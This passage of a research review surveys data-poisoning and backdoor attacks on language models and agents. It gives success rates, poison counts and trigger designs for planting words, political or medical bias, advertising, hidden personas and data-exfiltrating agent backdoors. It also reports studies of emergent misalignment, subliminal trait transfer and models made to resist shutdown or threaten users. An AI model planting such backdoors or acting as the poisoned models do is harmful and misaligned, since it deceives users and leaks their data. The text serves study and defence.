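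The poisoning hardly changed answers on related topics. The share of negative answers rose from 0% to 1.5% for Kamala Harris and from 35.5% to 36.0% for Donald Trump. On general instructions, GPT-4 rated the poisoned model's answers 5.0 out of 10, against 5.1 for the clean model. On questions about Biden, however, the rating fell from 7.3 to 5.3, a drop that a tester checking that topic might notice.

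Adding unbiased data about the topic weakened the attack. With 0.5% of the training set poisoned, adding an equal amount of unbiased data about Biden cut the share of negative answers from 44.5% to 21.5%, and adding twice as much cut it to 13.0%. Honest complaints about the kettle would have had the same effect in the earlier example. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data strengthened a backdoor, but their clean data lacked the trigger. Adding unbiased data is a limited defence because nobody can include balanced answers on every subject an attacker might choose.

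### PoisonForge

The early studies used different models, aims and measures, so their success rates are hard to compare. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) used the same design to test 12 open models from five families, with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each training set had 1,000 clean examples, 50 from each of 20 tasks, plus 10 poisoned examples from a target task outside those 20. The main target task was writing a poem from a title. The others were writing a story around given facts and expanding a short summary into a story.

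GPT-4o wrote the poisoned answers, and a second model scored how naturally the planted word fitted in. The researchers varied four things:

- **Type of word:** a year, a bird, a place or a person's name.
- **Fixed word or category:** either one fixed word, such as "Guatemala", or any member of a category, such as the countries of Central America.
- **Mentions:** one or five in each poisoned answer.
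- **Answer length:** about 100, 500 or 1,000 words.

Attack success is the share of answers on the target task that contain the planted word, or any word from the category, measured on 500 new prompts. The spillover rate is the same share for 500 prompts from 50 other tasks. An attacker wants attack success near 100% and spillover near zero.

On the poem task, with 500-word answers, 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% attack success in their most vulnerable configuration. The exception, Mistral-7B, reached 57.1%, and the highest rate was 91.5%. Across all models and all 16 combinations of the other three settings, the mean was 38.8%. Spillover averaged 0.47%. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point, rising about as often as they fell.

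The maximum matters because attackers can test designs on public models and discard those that fail. But an attacker with a fixed aim has less choice, so someone who wants a particular singer mentioned isn't helped by years being easy to plant. Picking the best of 16 results also favours lucky runs. The mean shows how much the result depends on the design, but it isn't the probability that a real attack would work, because it weights weak and strong designs equally. It also covers only poems. The means for the other tasks were 22.0% for expanding a summary and 12.3% for stories built around given facts.

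### What strengthens or weakens the attack

The 38.8% is the average of four quite different figures:

| What the attacker plants | One mention per poisoned answer | Five mentions |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed word | 26.0% | 57.7% |
| Any word from a category | 21.1% | 50.4% |

Repetition roughly doubled attack success, presumably because each extra mention gives the model another token to learn from in training. Targeting a category instead of a fixed word worked better for years but worse for names. With five mentions, the attack succeeded 77.9% of the time for the year category and 64.5% for a fixed year. For names, it succeeded 12.7% of the time for the category and 50.4% for a fixed name. The poisoned examples for the year category contained seven different years, but the trained models produced 39 on average, so they had learned to insert any year, not just the ones they had seen. With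 names, they mostly repeated two or three singers from the training data.

Some of this success may not be due to poisoning. One of the fixed words was "birds", and unpoisoned models put birds in poems too. The researchers checked that models never used the planted words on the other tasks before fine-tuning, but this doesn't show how often the models already used them in poems.

Longer answers were harder to poison. With one mention of a fixed word, average success fell from 33.7% for 100-word answers to 26.0% at 500 words and 11.4% at 1,000. Sun, Suri and colleagues think the word gets lost in the surrounding text. In a follow-up with one model, they always put the word near the start of the 1,000-word training answers, and success for the year rose from 13.2% to 45.6%. Putting it near the end raised success to 32.2%. A predictable position therefore seems to matter as well as length.

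The attack also tended to succeed less often on tasks with longer inputs. A poem title averages three words, while the facts for a story average 56 and leave the model less room to add an unrelated country. A classifier given each configuration's settings and the task's input length predicted whether success would be high, medium or low on a task it hadn't trained on. It was right 82.6% of the time for the story built around facts and 74.7% for the expanded summary. An attacker might therefore be able to choose an effective configuration without testing every one, although three tasks are little evidence for a general rule.

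Model size had no clear effect once the researchers controlled for the other settings (a partial correlation of 0.05, p = 0.129). Within model families, however, the poem results do seem to change with size. The mean rose from 30.1% to 52.2% between the 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2 models, then fell to 47.6% at 32 billion. It also rose with size in Qwen 3 and, slightly, in Llama. It fell in Gemma 2, which Bowen and colleagues had also found to be the exception in their comparison. Design matters more than size, but these figures don't rule out a modest effect of size.

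The training method made a bigger difference. On three models, LoRA adapters gave a mean success rate of 43.1%, while training all the weights gave 4.7%. It would be unwise to rely on full training as a defence. PoisonForge used a learning rate ten times lower for it, and a lower learning rate is known to raise the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. Yan and colleagues also found the opposite, with 44.5% negative answers about Biden after full training and 33.0% after LoRA.

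### Computing the loss on every token

PoisonForge also tested computing the training loss on the instruction as well as the response, a simple setting that weakens the attack. The loss usually covers only the response, so all of the training signal comes from text that may contain the poison. Including the instruction makes the model learn to predict the user's words too. If the instruction and response are equally long, half the terms in the loss then come from text with no planted word.

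With the loss on all tokens, mean attack success on the poem task fell from 38.6% to 17.7% across three models. The size of the benefit varied a great deal:

| Model | Loss on response only | Loss on all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 33.5% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 45.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen 2, 7 billion | 37.1% | 4.4% |

Unlike most other defences, this setting can be changed by a buyer who doesn't know the topic, the task or the planted word. But each run had only ten poisoned examples, and an attacker could supply more. In a separate test on the fact-based story with the ordinary loss, doubling the number to 20 increased attack success in seven of eight configurations. The loss setting probably makes attacks harder rather than preventing them. The comparison also doesn't show whether models learn their legitimate tasks equally well when the loss covers all tokens.

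### From harmless words to harmful bias

Mentioning Guatemala in a poem is harmless, and PoisonForge counts the word whether the poem praises the country or insults it, whereas a propagandist needs the model's answers to favour one side. The planted word also doesn't contradict anything the model learned earlier.

In a follow-up, the same group went a little further and also planted whole sentences (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026). The paper, *Localize-and-Detect*, is mainly about an audit that finds planted content by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. The group trained 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B with 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples. In 53 of them, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers on the target task. Only three of the 36 attacks on a long narrative task reached that rate.

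The bias also spread to other tasks more than PoisonForge's average spillover rate suggests. In 23 of the 108 models, the content appeared in at least 60% of answers on some other task. Averaging over 50 tasks can hide this, because a word that appeared in every answer on one task would add only two percentage points to the average.

Yan and colleagues provide more direct evidence of political bias than PoisonForge does, though their evidence comes from a 2023 model. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) reports that 100 ideologically slanted pairs could shift a model's leaning, even when such pairs made up only 2% of the training data. GPT-3.5 was more susceptible than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The shift also spread to unrelated topics, whereas the bias against Biden in Yan and colleagues' study hardly spread. Perhaps a consistent ideology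 gives a model a general pattern to learn, while hostility to one person doesn't. Such spread would make a broad political slant easier to discover than a narrow one.

Medical bias seems to need far more poisoned data than PoisonForge's ten examples in a thousand. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned several models on answers to real patient notes. GPT-4o recommended vaccination in 99.5% of test cases after training on clean answers and in 20.4% after training on poisoned ones. Its recommendations of dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% to 60.2%. Scores on medical exams changed little. But these harmful results came from training sets that contained only poisoned answers. When the researchers mixed in clean ones, the harmful behaviour grew with the poisoned share, and for X-rays and CT scans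 it levelled off only when that share reached about 75%.

Advertising is the closest case to what PoisonForge measured, since it also involves planting a name. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, made a model recommend a fictional company when it summarised product reviews. They used 25 poisoned examples in a training set of 10,000, or 0.25%. The model inserted the recommendation in 69.4% of its product review summaries and in none of its answers on other tasks, including closely related ones such as summarising film reviews. A review is a much longer input than a poem title and constrains the answer more, so a constrained task isn't necessarily safe.

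### Bias that passes from a teacher model to a student

Chaudhari and colleagues mainly studied whether such bias spreads through distillation, in which a developer has a larger "teacher" model answer a set of prompts and trains a smaller "student" model on the answers. Many small models are trained this way. In this study, the teacher had 9 billion parameters and the student 2 billion. The attacker altered only the teacher's training data, yet the student advertised the company in 76.9% of its review summaries.

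The gap between 69.4% and 76.9% is within the variation between runs, but the student was also more biased than the teacher in the other pairings the researchers tried, including pairs from different model families. One possible reason is that the student saw more biased examples. The teacher learned from 25 poisoned examples, then answered 500 review prompts for the student. If 69.4% of those answers carried the advertisement, the student saw about 347.

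Spreading 50 poisoned examples over many tasks gave a larger increase. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher inserted the advertisement 5.6% of the time and the student 33.4%. An advertisement that appears across many tasks would be easier to notice than one confined to review summaries, but it would reach more users.

The researchers also planted phishing links, American settings in children's poems, meat dishes in recipe summaries, weak randomness in password code, and imports of an unvetted code library. The student's rate was higher than the teacher's each time, for example 89.0% compared with 76.0% for the poems. The poems and recipes were stand-ins for propaganda, which the researchers' organisation didn't allow them to test. They are better stand-ins than a single planted word because the model has to change the content of its answer, but it still doesn't have to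 argue for anything false or contested.

A developer who distils from a poisoned teacher may never be able to inspect the original 25 examples. Several automatic checks failed even when applied to those examples directly. The poisoned answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, against 14.1 for clean ones, so a filter that removes odd-looking text would have kept them. A toxicity detector scored them zero, and a 32-billion-parameter model asked to rate bias scored them no differently from clean answers. Chaudhari and colleagues propose task-specific rules instead, such as forbidding a review summary from suggesting another product. That rule would catch this advertisement, but a developer would have to anticipate the kind of bias to write it.

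## Harmless-looking examples that change behaviour more widely

The poisoned answers described so far contained what the attacker wanted to plant, such as a brand name or a hostile opinion, so someone who guessed the aim could search for it. Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways that none of its examples demonstrate. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case at Anthropic in which a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the deployed model more dishonest.

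Harmless-looking examples can change a model's wider behaviour in at least four ways, which have different causes and limits. First, ordinary training can weaken a model's refusals. Second, training on bad data in one narrow area can cause misbehaviour in many others. Third, a model can pick up a preference from text that never mentions it. Fourth, facts that are harmless individually can together lead a model to adopt a harmful persona.

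### Ordinary training that weakens refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether this training survives customisation. They wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. They gave these instructions to Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo before and after fine-tuning, and used GPT-4 to score the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

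Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it answer nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples with no explicitly toxic content had much the same effect, so a dataset can pass an example-by-example check and still do harm. Ordinary datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, also weakened the refusals of both models tested, though less. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget its safety training while learning new material, or that training it to be more helpful may make it less likely to refuse.

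The result still holds for newer models and for data that is even less likely to contain anything harmful. In *RefusalGuard*, a 2026 paper on preserving refusals, LoRA training on school maths problems substantially weakened the safety behaviour of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than harmful data did. Inspecting the maths problems more closely would not have revealed the risk. Li and colleagues point out that drift can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

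How much safety a model loses depends on the data, and researchers disagree about which benign examples cause the loss. They have pointed to examples that resemble harmful ones, statistical outliers, overlap with the original safety data, and general instructions as opposed to narrow tasks. The largest figure comes from *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), where the success rate of harmful requests rose from single digits to 87.12% in the worst case across three models and four datasets. The researchers had filtered the benign recordings by proximity to harmful material, so a random sample would probably do less damage.

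Fine-tuned models seem to still recognise harmful requests after they stop refusing them. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. A simple classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The audio study also found that models could detect harmful requests they no longer refused. This fits the argument in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) that benign training disrupts the mechanism connecting recognition to refusal, which would also explain why safety is fairly easy to restore. Other researchers attribute the loss of refusals to the training settings or the shape of the loss function, and these explanations could all be partly right.

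Anyone who downloads a fine-tuned model should therefore expect weaker refusals even from an honest maker.

### Narrow bad data that causes broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for Python code, each paired with code containing a security flaw. The user had not asked for the flaw, and the answer contained no mention of it. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

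Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither seemed to cause broad misbehaviour. Since the second control contained exactly the same code, Betley and colleagues concluded that the misbehaviour depended on the apparent malice of the answers.

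The best-known figure for the effect, 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. For their own replication, they wrote 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The open model DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this one with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

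A judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. Because any fine-tuning can lower the score a little, Schreiber and Goldstein measured the gap in scores between a model trained on insecure code and a copy trained on secure code. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o. They also trained 12 open models twice each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (gaps of 3.1 and 4.4 points) and Qwen3-235B (1.0 and 1.2 points) had a significant gap both times, and three others had one in a single run. Larger models tended to have larger gaps (r = 0.67, p = 0.012), but this correlation is based on 13 models and uses an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size.

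The misbehaviour appeared late in training, after the models had mostly learned to write the insecure code. In five of the seven affected runs of open models, stopping early avoided any significant gap while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned of the task. But the task was writing insecure code, so a buyer who stopped early would still have a model that writes flawed programs. Early stopping may also hide the broad misbehaviour in some models. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen model did about as badly as the fully trained one, but the early-stopped DeepSeek model did no worse than its secure-code copy.

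Dubiński and colleagues give a more general reason to distrust a clean test result. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which other researchers had proposed as a remedy. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. They then asked the same questions with a system prompt that required answers in a code-like format. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. The models had learned to misbehave when a prompt looked like the insecure code in their training data, so the code-like format worked like a backdoor trigger, although nobody had chosen it.

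The cue for misaligned answers can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which one in five was for a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, and these did not have to be about cooking.

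Further training helped more than mixing. After GPT-4o had learned from the insecure code, training it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation lowered its rate to 0.41% with the code-like format, which was still about ten times the rate without that format.

GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching control, too, gave some misaligned answers: 7.1% when the test questions resembled its training requests, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%. A legitimate reason in the request therefore reduced the harm but did not always remove it. Schreiber and Goldstein's test sentences contained no cues from the training data, so some of the open models that passed may also misbehave when such cues are present.

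Testers could choose better questions if they knew where misbehaviour was likely to appear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

### Traits carried by unrelated text

A reader could find bad code in the insecure code dataset, but Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can also pick up a preference from text with no visible connection to it. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a student model on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. A misaligned teacher passed on its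 misalignment in the same way. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. The German backdoor described earlier, which a model learned from number lists, is another case.

Instruction datasets mostly contain prose, so Gisler and colleagues tested prose. They wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase them after instructing it to love a particular animal. They kept only paraphrases that a second model rated as almost perfectly faithful, then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of them. As a control, they trained another copy on paraphrases produced without that instruction.

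| Teacher's favourite animal | Increase over the control, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

The student picked up the teacher's preference even when the sentences contradicted it. When a dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults to dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins rose by 18.1 points. The neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults made no significant difference, so the mention of dolphins alone doesn't explain the result. Another model checked the paraphrased insults and found that fewer than 0.5% had softened the meaning. But no human checked the paraphrases systematically, and the effect was small or absent for three of the five animals.

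Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer the most complete explanation so far. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, whatever the teacher is writing about. They measured this direction as

v = average over prompts x of [h(cat instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

where h stands for the activations just before the model answers. The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. A student training on those numbers can lower its loss by learning the same shift, and that shift also makes it favour cats when someone asks about animals.

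To test this, they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the data, and the student picked up almost none of the preference. Adding the direction to a teacher that had no cat instruction was enough to pass on the preference. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of the learned behaviour, which leaves some of it unexplained. Across 16 animals, the preferences that passed on best were those that v could produce when added directly to an untrained model.

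This also explains why the student normally has to start from the same model as the teacher. Another model represents cats differently, so learning the teacher's shift would not help it predict the teacher's numbers. The training algorithm matters too. Plain gradient descent failed because a few adapter weights with very large gradients drowned out the small, consistent signal. With Adam, a widely used method that scales each weight's step separately, the student was able to learn from that signal.

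Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, also found that the effect was strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank (the width of the adapter's two thin matrices) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect depended on the system prompt too. In one case, wolves appeared in 50.4% of a student model's answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, and in 12.9% when it had none, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

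"Artifact" may be too strong a word. Clarke and colleagues also saw the German behaviour with full training, although in most of those runs it disappeared as training continued. Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning in models trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its training method. Still, these conditions make number lists unreliable for attacking a stranger whose base model, settings and system prompt the attacker can't control.

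### Harmless facts that add up to a persona

A model can also infer from a set of facts something that no single fact reveals. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues published a study of what they called inductive backdoors, and Dubiński and colleagues describe one of its experiments. The dataset held 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, such as one that gave Wagner as a favourite composer. Each question asked for the answer in the same unusual format. Another 3,000 examples were ordinary instructions and maths problems.

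GPT-4.1 trained on this dataset behaved normally and called itself ChatGPT. When a prompt asked for the unusual format, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. The data contained no examples of this harmful behaviour. The model had inferred who would give those 90 answers and extended the persona to new questions. A buyer who noticed the format in those 90 examples could have tested the model with prompts that asked for it.

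The ordinary examples helped hide the backdoor, as clean data did in the agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained. Clarke and colleagues report that a model trained on the 90 facts alone adopted the persona with or without the format.

Dubiński and colleagues tried a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, a system prompt gives an innocent reason for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model links the behaviour to that prompt and doesn't show it elsewhere. In nine of ten runs, the inoculated model almost never claimed to be Hitler when it had no system prompt. But with the training prompt, it did so nearly 100% of the time, and some prompts with similar wording or the opposite meaning also brought the persona back. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, so developers can't assume that the method will either succeed or fail.

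Another experiment in the December 2025 study trained GPT-4.1 on obsolete bird names from an 1838 book. The model began to answer general questions as if it lived in the 19th century, but the effect was much weaker in open models. Clarke and colleagues found that contrasting data could strengthen it. They trained Qwen3-8B on 600 obsolete names, each given in reply to a request that mentioned one particular first name. The model then wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to prompts with that first name. Adding 20,000 requests with other first names, answered with current bird names, raised this to 71.9%. The researchers say the judge model was lenient, so the size of the increase is more informative than either figure.

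### Deliberate poison after filtering and paraphrase

Most of these experiments concerned side effects or artificial data such as number lists. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden preferences could work as a deliberate attack on an ordinary instruction dataset. A model that favoured Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom wrote the answers, none of which openly favoured the subject. After training, the researchers asked the student model 50 versions of a question about favourites, such as its favourite country, and counted how often it named the attacker's subject. Students trained on clean data almost never named it.

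They then gave the defender unrealistic advantages. One defence used a judge model that was given the attacker's subject and an explanation of how the attack worked. Another used a different model to paraphrase every answer. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1. The control removed a random 10% of the data.

| Subject | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
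| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences, and none reliably stopped the attack. They call the reductions from the two strongest, a judge and paraphrasing, "marginal", which is fair for the judge but understates the effect of paraphrasing. Averaged over the four subjects and two student models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini), the attack's success rate was 58% with random removal, 51% with the judge and 36% with paraphrasing. For Reagan in GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing cut it from 78% to 24%.

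Unlike ordinary subliminal learning, the attack did not need a shared base model. Answers from Google's Gemma 3 changed GPT-4.1, but with number lists the effect had almost vanished when a Qwen model was trained on data from GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that all large models learn similar associations between styles of wording and well-known people or places, so prose can carry a signal that numbers can't. The explanation by Blank and colleagues doesn't seem to cover this case. When Draganov and colleagues produced the data by shifting a teacher's activations directly, the attitude mostly failed to pass on, even though the text openly expressed it.

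The attacker needs a large share of the data. In the main experiments every example was poisoned, which is possible for someone who publishes a whole dataset but not for someone who slips in a few rows. Success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. A buyer could therefore weaken this attack by adding clean data from another source. This conflicts with Clarke and colleagues' results, but their poisoned examples contained a trigger that clean data could isolate, and the basic version of this attack has no trigger.

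A version with a trigger also remained effective after the judge's screening and the paraphrasing, and questioning the finished model revealed this version less often than the one without a trigger. Gisler and colleagues suggest checking where data came from and testing the model that wrote it. These checks make sense for a company that generates its own data, but the buyer of a shared dataset usually has to rely on the publisher to say which model wrote the answers and what instructions it had.

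### What a reader of the data can see

In some of these datasets, the harm is visible in single examples. A programmer could find the flaws in the insecure code, and a cook could find the poison in the fish recipes. A careful reader would have enough reason to reject these examples, even though they would not show how far the misbehaviour might spread.

Other harm is visible only in the whole set. An answer about Wagner is suspicious only as one of 90 answers that fit the same man. An obsolete bird name could be a quirk until the reader notices that all the names are obsolete. Draganov and colleagues found that a judge model told about the biography attack could pick out all the facts, but a real buyer would rarely know what to look for.

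Software may find patterns across a dataset that people cannot. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the instruction that best explained a teacher model's outputs as a whole. Their method, SALVE, reliably recovered a readable prompt naming the hidden trait in the standard subliminal learning set-up. It sometimes found the trait even when a student model failed to learn it. Tracing the effect back to individual examples seems less promising, since *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) has the subtitle "Not Reliably".

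Some harm depends on the model or on the other training data, so it can't be found in single examples or in the dataset by itself. The maths problems that weaken refusals contain nothing harmful for an inspection to find. Misaligned behaviour can also depend on the clean data around the examples, as the German backdoor did. Clarke and colleagues used examples in which a model games a test under a system prompt that encourages this. Qwen3-8B trained on these alone gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When the examples made up a fifth of the training set and the rest were ordinary answers, the rate peaked at 15.7% under that prompt, but was 4.5% under a normal one. A buyer therefore has to test suspicious examples in the same mixture as the final training run.

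Ye and colleagues measured how well experts can predict a dataset's side effects from its contents. They used automated searches to produce 6,575 small datasets, each of which made a 1.7-billion-parameter model more likely to show one of eight unwanted behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user. A judge model rated many of them as natural as real training data. One contained everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

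The researchers showed 64 of these datasets to machine-learning researchers, who could read all of the roughly 150 rows in each and had to pick the resulting behaviour from the list of eight. In 63% of trials, the 21 who passed an attention check chose a behaviour that the dataset caused. Guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets caused several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 scored 86%, but this overstates its skill, because it named the behaviour the search had aimed for in 57% of trials and most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets happened to cause. On this stricter measure, the human experts scored 21%, and guessing would have scored 12.5%.

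Ye and colleagues searched for datasets with unpredictable effects, so these figures don't show how often ordinary data behaves this way. Many of the effects were small, and some did not reappear when the researchers trained the model again. But 72% of the datasets also increased the behaviour in all five other models the researchers tried, including one with 14 billion parameters, as did 53% of the datasets that every automated auditor had missed.

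## Poisoned action records in training data for AI agents

In most of the attacks described so far, the payload was text, which did harm only if somebody read or relied on it. When a model runs an agent, the payload can be an action, such as deleting a folder or sending a customer's address to a stranger's server.

### How agents learn from records of actions

An agent works in a loop in which the surrounding software shows the model an observation, such as a customer's message, a web page or the output of a command. The model writes an action, the software carries it out, and the result becomes the next observation. An action record, which researchers usually call a trace or trajectory, is the log of one run. *Agent Data Protocol* (2025), a proposal for a common format, divides actions into tool calls, code and messages.

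Fine-tuning on these records works as it does on instruction pairs, except that the model has an action to predict at every step. If o stands for an observation and a for an action, then

loss for one record = sum over steps t of −ln p(a_t given o_1, a_1, …, o_t)

The observations add nothing to the loss, because the agent never has to write them, but each action depends on them. Suppose a shop trains a customer service agent on data that includes one poisoned record. In that record, a customer asks for a new delivery address, and the agent looks up the account. The account data contains an ordinary-looking sentence that serves as the trigger. The agent sends the customer's details to an outside server, then changes the address and tells the customer it has done so. Training on this record makes the leak more likely whenever that sentence appears, just as training on the poisoned reviews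 made "Positive" more likely for the kettle. Once the agent is in use, the software executes the call that leaks the details as soon as the model writes it, and the customer sees only the final message.

A poisoned record is hard to spot by reading. An agent booking a courier should send the customer's address to an outside server, so a malicious call that does the same looks wrong only to someone who has followed the whole exchange. The records are also long. *SoFT* (2026), a study of fine-tuning methods, used several thousand agent records averaging roughly 6,000 tokens, and the agent had written only about 14% of those tokens.

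Good records are much harder to collect than instruction pairs, which gives developers a reason to share them. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) drew on 345,667 complete, publicly released records from 21 benchmarks. The origin of shared records can be unclear. *SoFT* reused two published collections, and its metadata does not identify the individual models that produced the records.

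### How many poisoned records it takes

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to plant a backdoor in an agent. The attacker could supply poisoned training records, publish a base model that already had a backdoor, or manipulate the environment in which a teacher model produced the records. Each backdoor was meant to make the agent send the user's personal details or current goal to an address the attacker had chosen.

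The researchers used two benchmarks, τ-Bench and WebArena. In τ-Bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated customer by looking up and changing orders or bookings. Its retail part has 500 training tasks and 115 test tasks, and its airline part has 25 of each. In WebArena, the agent operates realistic websites, and they tested it on 165 tasks. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters for τ-Bench, and Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B for WebArena.

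For the first route, they added poisoned records to 4,000 clean retail records. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned records, worked about 1% of the time with 80, and worked 97.1% of the time with 100. A buyer who tested that last dataset by training on a random 40% of it would include only about 40 poisoned records, and might see no sign of the backdoor even if the trigger came up.

On WebArena, the fewest poisoned records that had any effect were 225, or 0.5% of a dataset of about 45,000, and 454 records (1%) gave a success rate of 99.1%. Each record in that dataset was a single observation and action, whereas a τ-Bench record was a whole conversation, so the two benchmarks' counts aren't directly comparable. Each benchmark had only one dataset size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned records from the effect of their share. Pallakonda and colleagues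 did separate them and found that the number mattered. Their agents needed at least 750 poisoned examples, and the gap between 100 and 750 is a good reason not to treat either figure as a safe limit.

The smaller Qwen model was harder to poison. The table shows the results on τ-Bench's retail tasks, where a poison rate of 5% means 200 poisoned records.

| Training | Tasks completed, 3B | Attack success, 3B | Tasks completed, 7B | Attack success, 7B |
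|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | – | 22.6% | – |
| Clean records | 36.8% | – | 41.7% | – |
| 5% poisoned | 33.0% | 47.0% | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| 25% poisoned | 34.5% | 99.7% | 36.5% | 100% |
| 50% poisoned | 29.6% | 100% | 39.1% | 100% |

Models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters were as vulnerable as the 7-billion-parameter one, with attack success of 99.7% at the 5% rate.

Boisvert and colleagues write that the poisoned models match clean ones on ordinary tasks. This slightly overstates the match, since every poisoned model in the table completed fewer tasks than the clean model of the same size. Most of the gaps are small enough to be chance, with a margin of about 2.6 points on each score, but they are all in the same direction. The gaps would hardly help someone who downloads the records, because they have no clean model to compare with. They would see that training on the records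 raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 22.6% to at least 35.4%, which makes the records look useful.

The backdoor also worked outside retail tasks. When the researchers gave the retail-trained agents airline tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model leaked data 82.1% of the time at the 5% poison rate. The 3-billion-parameter model leaked data only 1.0% of the time at that rate, but 54.6% of the time at a 50% poison rate.

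### Meaningful and random triggers

On WebArena, Boisvert and colleagues found that a passage of ordinary prose hidden in the web page made a better trigger than a string of random-looking identifiers, even though the clean data contains nothing like the string.

| Trigger | Attack success, 5% poisoned | Attack success, 25% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, 100 tokens | 98.2% | about 100% |
| Prose, 500 tokens | 90.9% | about 100% |
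| Random, 100 tokens | 8.4% | 59.0% |
| Random, 500 tokens | 0.6% | 67.9% |

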